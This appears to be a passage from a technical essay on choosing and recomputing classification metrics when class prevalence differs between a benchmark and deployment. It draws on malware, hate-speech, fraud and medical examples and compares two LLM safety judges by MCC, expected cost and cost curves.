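Nobody has to rebuild a benchmark to correct for its class mix. If the error rates carry over, which is the assumption of prior shift, the correction takes four steps:

1. Measure TPR and FPR on the benchmark.
2. Estimate the prevalence π where the classifier will be used.
3. Use π, TPR and FPR to work out the four shares of the confusion matrix, as in the first section.
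4. Calculate any metric from those four shares.

Guesné and colleagues call the table in step 3 the derived confusion matrix. The calculation needs only these two rates from Joyce and colleagues, who report a TPR of 94.48% at an FPR of 1% for their main detector.

| Share of malicious files | Precision | F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the benchmark) | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.936 | 0.967 |
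| 1% | 0.488 | 0.644 | 0.675 | 0.967 |
| 0.1% | 0.086 | 0.158 | 0.284 | 0.967 |

One alarm in a hundred is false on the benchmark, but more than nine in ten are false when only one file in a thousand is malicious. Joyce and colleagues point out that many malware detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%.

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, put the correction into a single weight. To get the precision at a reference prevalence π₀ from a test set with prevalence π, they multiply the number of false positives by

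w = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)]

and use the usual formula, TP / (TP + w · FP). Putting this precision into the formula for F1 gives the calibrated F1, which *Steering LLMs?* also uses. For the judges' test set and a reference prevalence of 1%, w is 8.96. Judge A's 133 false alarms then count as 1,192 and judge B's 69 as 618. The calibrated F1 is 0.094 for A and 0.126 for B, the same values as in the table of averages.

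Siblini and colleagues work on payment fraud, where the share of fraudulent transactions can change tenfold from one day to the next. A fall in F1 can then mean either that the model has got worse or that there was less fraud that day, and calibrated F1 distinguishes between the two. They checked the formula on a set of card transactions, 0.17% of which were fraudulent. For each of several reference prevalences, they discarded random transactions until the set had that prevalence, calculated AUPRC, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average was very close to the value from the formula.

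Guesné and colleagues show that balanced MCC, which is MCC at a prevalence of 50%, reduces to

balanced MCC = J / √[1 − (TPR − specificity)²]

so it equals J when the classifier does equally well on both classes and is further from 0 otherwise.

The choice of reference prevalence can again change which classifier ranks best. Guesné and colleagues recommend 50% for comparing results across test sets. Siblini and colleagues advise against an arbitrary reference, and they support this with an experiment in which they ranked 30 models on each of more than 600 public data sets under several metrics and measured how well the rankings agreed. Across the whole collection, where most data sets had fairly balanced classes, even the two least similar metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.81.

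On the four data sets with less than 1% positives, the metrics often disagreed about the best model, and the metrics calibrated to 50% agreed better with AUROC than with their uncalibrated versions. Four data sets are few, but the formulas predict this result. Calibrating to 50% is useful for checking whether one model has changed, but if the goal is to choose a model for use at 1% prevalence, it reproduces the balanced leaderboard, where judge A ranks first.

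Brabec and colleagues prefer not to choose a single prevalence. They show one pair of classifiers whose F1 ranking reverses as prevalence changes and another whose AUPRC ranking reverses. They advise replacing tables of F1 or AUPRC with plots of the score against prevalence, with prevalence on a logarithmic axis and the test set's prevalence marked.

A plot of a metric against prevalence takes little space and shows where classifiers change rank. One such plot, for a classifier with TPR 0.6 and FPR 0.001, shows precision falling from 86% at a prevalence of 1% to 38% at 0.1% and 6% at 0.01%.

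### How many negatives it takes to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%

The recomputed scores are only as accurate as the estimates of TPR and FPR. When positives are rare in use, small errors in FPR matter most, because the formula multiplies them by the number of negatives per positive.

With 10,000 negatives and a true FPR of 0.1%, the expected number of false positives is 10, but chance can produce as few as 4 or as many as 17. The measured FPR can therefore range from 0.04% to 0.17%. At a TPR of 0.6 and a prevalence of 0.1%, those two FPRs give precisions of 60% and 26%, while the true FPR gives 38%.

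The relative error depends almost entirely on the number of false positives, k. Its standard deviation is about 1/√k, so a 95% margin of ±r requires k = (1.96/r)². Dividing k by the FPR gives the number of negatives needed.

| 95% margin on an FPR of 0.1% | False positives needed | Negatives needed |
|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | about 15,000 |
| ±20% | 96 | about 96,000 |
| ±10% | 384 | about 384,000 |

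With 303,000 benign files, Joyce and colleagues can measure an FPR of 0.1% to within about 11%. Their benchmark has the wrong class mix for almost any use, but it is excellent for estimating error rates. With only 100 negatives, as in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, a classifier that raises no false alarms could still have a true FPR of up to 3%. At that FPR and a prevalence of 1%, about three quarters of all flags would be false even with perfect recall.

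Brabec and colleagues prove a bound that can be used to plan a test set: at any prevalence, the range of precision values consistent with the margins of error on TPR and FPR is no wider than the larger of the two relative margins. If TPR is 0.6 ± 0.06 and FPR is 0.001 ± 0.0001, both relative margins are 10%, so the precision range is at most 0.10 wide. If the margin on FPR grows to 0.0005, it is still small in absolute terms, but the relative margin is 50% and the bound becomes 0.50. The exact range at the worst prevalence is then 0.31 wide, from 0.34 to 0.66.

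Brabec and colleagues' main argument against resampling a test set to match the mix in use is that discarding examples makes the precision estimate noisier. They illustrate it with ResNet-50, an image classifier, as a detector of agamas, a kind of lizard, in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, 50 of which show an agama. To estimate precision at a prevalence of 1%, one can keep all the images and calculate it from the true and false positive rates, or discard random negatives until 5,000 images remain. They did the second 30 times, and the precision-recall curves varied considerably from one sample to the next, because a reduced set contains few false positives. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it gives about 5, compared with about 50 in the full set.

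The 2020 article reverses some of the advice Brabec and Machlica gave in 2018. They wrote then that a test set should resemble the true distribution as closely as possible, ideally with no sampling, and offered the formula for cases where that was impractical. The later position is better supported when the cases within each class are representative, so collecting only convenient negatives is still a mistake.

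Lovell, Miller and colleagues (2022) add in *Never mind the metrics* that this kind of uncertainty can easily exceed the differences between the classifiers being compared, especially when one class is rare. Recomputing a score at a new prevalence does not reduce this uncertainty.

### When the cases change along with the mix

The four steps fail if the positives or negatives in use differ from those in the benchmark. Benchmark builders often cause this by removing doubtful cases. Joyce and colleagues, for example, label a file as benign if no antivirus product flags it and as malicious if at least five unrelated products do, and they discard the files in between. A detector in use must judge those files too, so its error rates are probably worse in use than on the benchmark, which would make the recomputed precision too high.

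Hate speech detection gives some idea of how much a ranking can change when both things happen at once. Tonneau and colleagues ran the same detectors on research data sets and on their random tweets. The mean average precision across all detectors and languages was 40% on the research data and 9.4% on the random tweets.

One study compared four detectors in each of eight languages, on research data and on random tweets: two general-purpose language models, the best open-source hate speech model, and Perspective, a widely used service for detecting toxic comments. Perspective ranks first in three languages on the research data and in seven on the random tweets. The top detector changes in Arabic, Indonesian, Spanish and Turkish, and 10 of the 48 pairs of detectors swap order between the two kinds of data. Some of these swaps may be due to chance, since only 0.3% of the Indonesian tweets, about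 60, are hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues attribute the poor results on random tweets largely to content. Offensive tweets that aren't hateful are between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones and make up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets. Political hate is common on Twitter but scarce in the research data. Both explanations are plausible, but prevalence alone could produce a drop of this size. If a detector's true and false positive rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 80% where 31% of texts are hateful to 6% where 0.7% are.

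Using the formula to recompute the research-data scores at a prevalence of 0.7% would show how much of the drop, and how many of the 10 swaps, come from the class mix. The rest would be due to content and chance.

Wrong labels also distort the error rates, and not equally for the two classes. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that 77% of its model's apparent misses on public safety benchmarks were harmless prompts that annotators had labeled harmful, while only 3% of its apparent false alarms were labeling mistakes. If a model appears to miss 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts and 77 of those are harmless, correcting the labels raises its TPR from 90% to 97.5%. This kind of check can only improve a model's measured error rates, because it covers only the prompts where the model's output differs from the benchmark's label. A harmless prompt that is both labeled and classified as harmful still counts as a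 correct detection.

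## Which metric should decide, and at which prevalence?

People who know that prevalence can reverse rankings tend to choose a metric in one of three ways. Some want a metric that ignores prevalence, because prevalence describes the test set and not the classifier. Others want it to use the prevalence where the classifier will work, because that is where its errors do harm. A third group thinks neither choice can settle a ranking until someone has said how bad each kind of error is. The third view is strongest for most decisions, but there is a good case for ignoring prevalence in one kind of work, measuring how often language models misbehave.

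### Judges that compare models

A safety team that wants to know which of several models breaks its rules least often gives them all the same prompts, runs a judge over the responses and compares the shares that the judge flags. Collot and colleagues argue that J is the right metric for choosing that judge. If a model violates the policy in a share x of its responses, the judge flags a share

y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x) = FPR + J · x

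When the team subtracts one model's share from another's, FPR cancels. A true difference of Δx therefore appears as Δy = J · Δx.

Suppose two models violate the policy in 8% and 12% of responses. Judge A flags 19.4% and 21.9%, and judge B flags 11.5% and 13.4%, so the true gap of 4 points shrinks to 2.5 points with A and 2.0 with B. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, whatever the models' violation rates. J stays the same if "safe" is made the positive class, and it doesn't depend on the class mix of the labeled set used to test the judges.

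The derivation is correct, but it leaves out sampling noise. Shrinkage alone does no harm, because anyone who knows a judge's error rates can undo it. For example, (19.4 − 14.5) / 0.614 gives back the 8%. The models end up in the wrong order only when sampling noise outweighs the gap between their flagged shares, and a flagged share gets noisier as it approaches half. For two similar models, the probability of getting the order right rises with J/√[q(1 − q)], where q is the share flagged. At any given violation rate, that quantity ranks judges exactly as MCC does.

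Once it accounts for noise, the argument favors the judge with the higher MCC at the models' own violation rates, which is A above 7.0% and B below. The choice between these two judges makes little difference, though. With 2,000 responses from each of two models that violate the policy 1% and 2% of the time, A ranks the models correctly about 70% of the time and B about 71%, although A's J is a quarter higher.

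Collot and colleagues also tested their recommendation in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models whose violation rates were drawn uniformly between 1% and 50%. They defined the best judge as the one that correctly ordered the most of the ten pairs of models, then checked whether using each metric on a labeled set alone would lead to choosing that judge.

| Metric | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
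|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy also had the smallest loss whether violations were common, uncommon or very rare in the labeled set. Accuracy's loss was more than twice as large on sets with at most 5% violations as on balanced sets.

The simulation's weak point is its choice of judges. Their TPR and FPR were independent draws from anywhere between 0 and 1, so half of them were worse than chance, and in one scenario out of eight all three were. Two such judges differ in J by 0.47 on average, about four times the gap between A and B. F1 does badly among these judges partly because it can rank a judge that flags nearly everything above a better one. When 20% of the labeled set are violations, a judge with TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.95 has a higher F1 than one with TPR 0.2 and FPR 0.05,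 even though the first puts models in reverse order. Nobody would shortlist that first judge, so the simulation supports using balanced accuracy to weed out bad judges but provides little evidence about how to choose between two decent ones.

It also leaves out MCC and kappa, and it never recomputes F1 or accuracy at the models' violation rates, which would have been fairer. The sample sizes are unclear because the main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 labeled examples, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results.

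Collot and colleagues note a more practical limit, which is that FPR cancels only if the judge has the same error rates on every model. Language models used as judges sometimes favor their own responses or those of related models. If A's FPR were two points higher on one model's responses than on another's, the extra flags would look like a true difference of about three points in violations, and no metric computed on a single pooled set would detect the difference in FPR.

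### Errors happen at the prevalence in use

When a judge filters responses on a live platform, its false alarms block real users and the bad responses it misses reach them. The number of each error depends on how common each class is on that platform. Drummond and Holte distinguish prevalence in the training data, in the test data and in deployment, and argue that only deployment prevalence should be used to estimate performance. For example, they cite a standard data set for finding splice sites in DNA in which half the examples are positive, whereas real DNA has about one positive for every twenty negatives.

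When 1% of cases are violations, A makes nearly twice as many errors as B, yet balanced accuracy still ranks A first. Godau and colleagues show in their experiments that balanced accuracy stays steady when the class mix shifts, but they accept that prevalence-dependent metrics can reflect clinical interests much better.

Error counts alone aren't enough to choose a classifier, even at the right prevalence. A catches more violations, but raises about 36 more false alarms for each extra one it catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a violation affects the people who see it.

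### What each error costs

If one false alarm costs 1 and one missed positive costs k, the average loss per case is

expected cost = k · π · (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) · FPR

The ranking depends only on the ratio k, since doubling both error costs doubles every classifier's total cost. The table gives the total cost per 1,000 responses, in units of one false alarm, for the two judges and the two constant rules, with the lowest in each column in bold.

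| | π = 1%, k = 20 | π = 1%, k = 50 | π = 8.3%, k = 20 | π = 8.3%, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 200 | 500 | 1,660 | 4,150 |
| Judge B | **161** | 291 | 789 | 1,869 |
| Judge A | 192 | **264** | **533** | 1,133 |
| Flags everything | 990 | 990 | 917 | **917** |

When 1% of responses are violations, judge B has the lower expected loss if a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, and judge A has the lower loss if a miss counts as much as 50. The two judges tie at 36. At 8.3% violations they tie at only 4, so A has the lower loss at both 20 and 50. At 50, though, blocking every response would give a lower loss than using A. A leaderboard of judges would not show this, because it leaves out constant rules such as blocking everything.

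Medical researchers usually use net benefit, which expresses expected cost as a gain. It counts true positives and subtracts the false positives divided by k. With 1% violations and k = 20, judge B's net benefit is equivalent to 19 caught violations per 10,000 responses and judge A's to 4, out of a possible 100. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that net benefit and expected cost always choose the same model at any given value of k, so the choice between them depends on which units people find easier to read.

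### The price hidden in each metric

Any metric that is a weighted sum of TPR and FPR ranks classifiers as expected cost does at some value of k, whether or not its user had a price in mind. Accuracy sets k = 1 at every prevalence. For balanced accuracy, the weights on TPR and FPR are equal, which requires kπ = 1 − π, so

k = (1 − π) / π

Balanced accuracy counts one miss as much as 99 false alarms when 1% of cases are positive, 11 when 8.3% are, and 1 when 50% are. Its ranking of classifiers stays the same at every prevalence only because this weight changes to compensate.

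Youden, who proposed J in 1950, wrote that it assumes false positives and false negatives are equally undesirable. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this is true only when half the people tested are ill. At any other prevalence J weights the two errors differently, and Smits objects that a doctor's values don't change with prevalence. Lung cancer is more common in men than in women, for example, but an oncologist is unlikely to mind missing it more in one sex than the other.

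J gives false alarms more weight relative to missed cases as prevalence rises, which is sometimes reasonable. Smits gives the example of a health system that screens a population in which few people are ill. A positive result there leads only to a doctor's appointment, so false alarms do little harm. Where most of the people tested are ill, a positive result may lead straight to an invasive procedure, so false alarms do more harm. J's weighting changes in the right direction in both settings, but it would be a coincidence if it changed by the right amount. Smits advises against using J by default but doesn't rule it out.

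F1 isn't a weighted sum of errors, so it doesn't give a miss a fixed weight relative to a false alarm. For small changes to a classifier's results, one more miss lowers F1 about as much as 2/F1 − 1 more false alarms. When 1% of cases are violations, that is about 20 false alarms for judge A and 15 for judge B. At 8.3%, it is a little over 3 for both. The lower a classifier's F1, the more a miss counts relative to a false alarm. I know of no application where it would make sense to weigh errors this way.

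### Cost curves

Prices and prevalences are usually uncertain, so a single expected cost can mislead as well. Drummond and Holte's cost curves show every combination at once. Prevalence and price affect the ranking only through kπ/(1 − π), the price of a miss times the number of positives per negative, so the horizontal axis can combine them into one number between 0 and 1:

x = kπ / (kπ + 1 − π)

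The vertical axis is expected cost divided by the cost of getting every case wrong. With these axes, each judge's straight line is the same one that gave the accuracy crossover earlier, so the two lines again cross at 26.6%.

The four columns of the cost table are at x = 16.8%, 33.6%, 64.4% and 81.9%. A constant rule beats both judges when x is below 11.7% or above 78.0%, as in the earlier ranking by accuracy.

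Drummond and Holte call the range where a classifier beats both constant rules its operating range, and they found that researchers can easily compare classifiers outside it. They approximately reproduced part of a published comparison of training methods on sonar data, in which one kind of error cost 1, 2, 5 or 10 times as much as the other. Even with the best of many decision trees at each point, the operating range was only 0.28 to 0.75 for one method and 0.25 to 0.82 for the other. The ratios of 5 and 10 fell outside both ranges, so at those ratios the comparison was between classifiers that did no better than a constant rule.

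A judge's line runs from its FPR to its miss rate, so its average over the whole axis is (FPR + 1 − TPR)/2, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is a fair summary for someone who thinks every value of x is equally likely, which hardly anyone does. Drummond and Holte quote a 1999 objection to AUROC by Adams and Hand, that an average over all possible cost ratios is worthless to someone who knows which side of the crossing point the real ratio lies on. Nearly three quarters of the axis is to the right of the point where the judges' lines cross, and all of it counts in A's favor, including the stretch above 78% where neither judge is worth using.

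Cost curves are limited by their assumption that error rates stay the same when prevalence changes. In *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, Holte (2006) replied to the statistician David Hand, who had argued that unpredictable changes in real use outweigh small differences between classifiers. Holte answered that cost curves deal with unknown costs and unknown class ratios, but that nobody yet knew how to deal with shifts in the distribution within a class.

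### Averaging over a plausible range

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* proposes a compromise between evaluating at a single prevalence and averaging over all of them. The user sets how heavily each type of error counts and gives a lower and an upper bound for the prevalence where the classifier will be used. The score is the average net benefit between those bounds. The average gives equal weight to equal intervals of the log-odds of prevalence, because the prevalence of a disease can differ by orders of magnitude between populations. With bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, about half of the weight falls below 1 in 1,000.

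The method is for models that produce probabilities. At each prevalence, it adjusts the probabilities by Bayes' rule and applies the threshold implied by the relative weight of false positives and false negatives. The average over prevalences reduces to a version of log loss with the probabilities clipped to the relevant range. Each case contributes its own term, so confidence intervals are easy to get by resampling. Unlike AUROC, the score also penalizes probabilities that are too high or too low when that would change a decision within the range.

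For judges that only answer yes or no, averaging over a range of prevalences adds less than it seems to. With the cost ratio fixed, the expected cost of a fixed operating point is linear in π, so its average over a range is exactly the cost at the average prevalence. For a range from 0.2% to 5% and a cost ratio of 20, the judges break even at a prevalence of 1.8%. The average prevalence is 1.5% if the log-odds are uniform, which gives B the lower expected cost, and 2.6% if prevalence itself is uniform, which gives A the lower expected cost. Experts can supply the bounds, but here the winner depends on how the prevalences between them are weighted.

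Millard and colleagues raise a related difficulty for averages over decision thresholds. Each threshold corresponds to a different relative cost of misses and false alarms, so an average has to assume how the two costs change across thresholds. Net benefit keeps the cost of a miss constant, while the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, keeps the sum of the two costs constant. Neither assumption holds in general. In prostate cancer screening, for example, older patients have fewer years of life to gain from detection and a higher risk of complications, so both costs change with age, and not necessarily by the same amount. The MIT-led method avoids this problem by fixing the relative cost and varying only the prevalence. The problem returns when the relative cost is also uncertain, and the team describes the formulas for that case as hard to interpret and slow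 to compute.

The evidence for the method is thin so far. Its one real example compares how well a single score for predicting deaths in intensive care works for African American and Caucasian patients. The team usefully attributes part of the gap between the groups to their different death rates and part to poor calibration, but says the public data are too few for general conclusions. The example also doesn't test whether the averaged score picks better models than expected cost at a single best guess.

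### Choosing and reporting

The most widely agreed guidance on choosing metrics comes from medical imaging. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework that 73 experts developed over two and a half years of workshops and surveys. Users first answer yes/no and multiple-choice questions about their problem, and the answers form its "fingerprint". Three of these questions matter most here: whether some errors are worse than others, whether the classes are very unequal in size, and whether the class mix of the test set reflects the population of interest.

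If some errors are worse than others, the framework generally recommends expected cost. Otherwise accuracy, balanced accuracy or MCC may be suitable, depending on how users answer its questions about class mix. It never recommends relying on a single number, and advises adding metrics for each class, a metric that covers all thresholds (AUROC by default) and confidence intervals for every metric.

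Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can show one set of metrics to be better than another, so their framework rests on agreement among experts. At most 7% of them dissented on any component. The group added expected cost late, after asking the wider community for comments. Godau and colleagues, several of whom worked on the framework, go further and want expected cost to become a default metric, calculated with the estimated prevalence where the classifier will be used. In their 30 imaging tasks, it predicted performance reliably even when the prevalence estimate was slightly wrong. However, they tested it only with all errors weighted equally, which makes it the same as the error rate.

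Put together with the crossover formulas, this guidance suggests the following procedure for two or more classifiers:

1. Write down what happens after a flag and after a miss. If the classifier's only job is to compare models, use MCC at the models' typical violation rates, and check that its error rates are similar on each model.
2. Set each threshold on data that is separate from the test set, then publish the whole confusion matrix, with confidence intervals for TPR and FPR.
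3. Drop any classifier that another one beats on both TPR and FPR. No price or prevalence can rescue it.
4. Estimate a range for the prevalence in use and a range for the price of a miss. Rough ranges will often do, and Smits notes that a judgment about which error matters more can be enough.
5. Calculate the expected cost of each remaining classifier, and of the two constant rules, across those ranges. If one of them is cheapest throughout, choose it.
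6. If the cheapest one changes within the ranges, report where it changes, and narrow down the prevalence or the price before choosing.
7. Report balanced accuracy or AUROC as well, so that readers can compare the results with those from other test sets.

Suppose a platform expects between 0.5% and 2% of responses to be violations. Judge B is better than judge A throughout that range if a miss is less than 18 times as bad as a false alarm, and A is better throughout if a miss is more than 72 times as bad. Between those ratios, the better judge depends on the prevalence. At 0.5%, B is worse than having no judge unless a miss is more than 26 times as bad as a false alarm.

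These limits are uncertain because they rest on only 83 violations. At a prevalence of 1%, the break-even weight for a miss is 36, but it would have been 57 if A had caught three fewer violations and B three more, and 26 if A had caught three more and B three fewer. A platform that gives a miss a weight of 40 can't yet tell which judge has the lower weighted error, and labeling more violations would help it more than another metric would.
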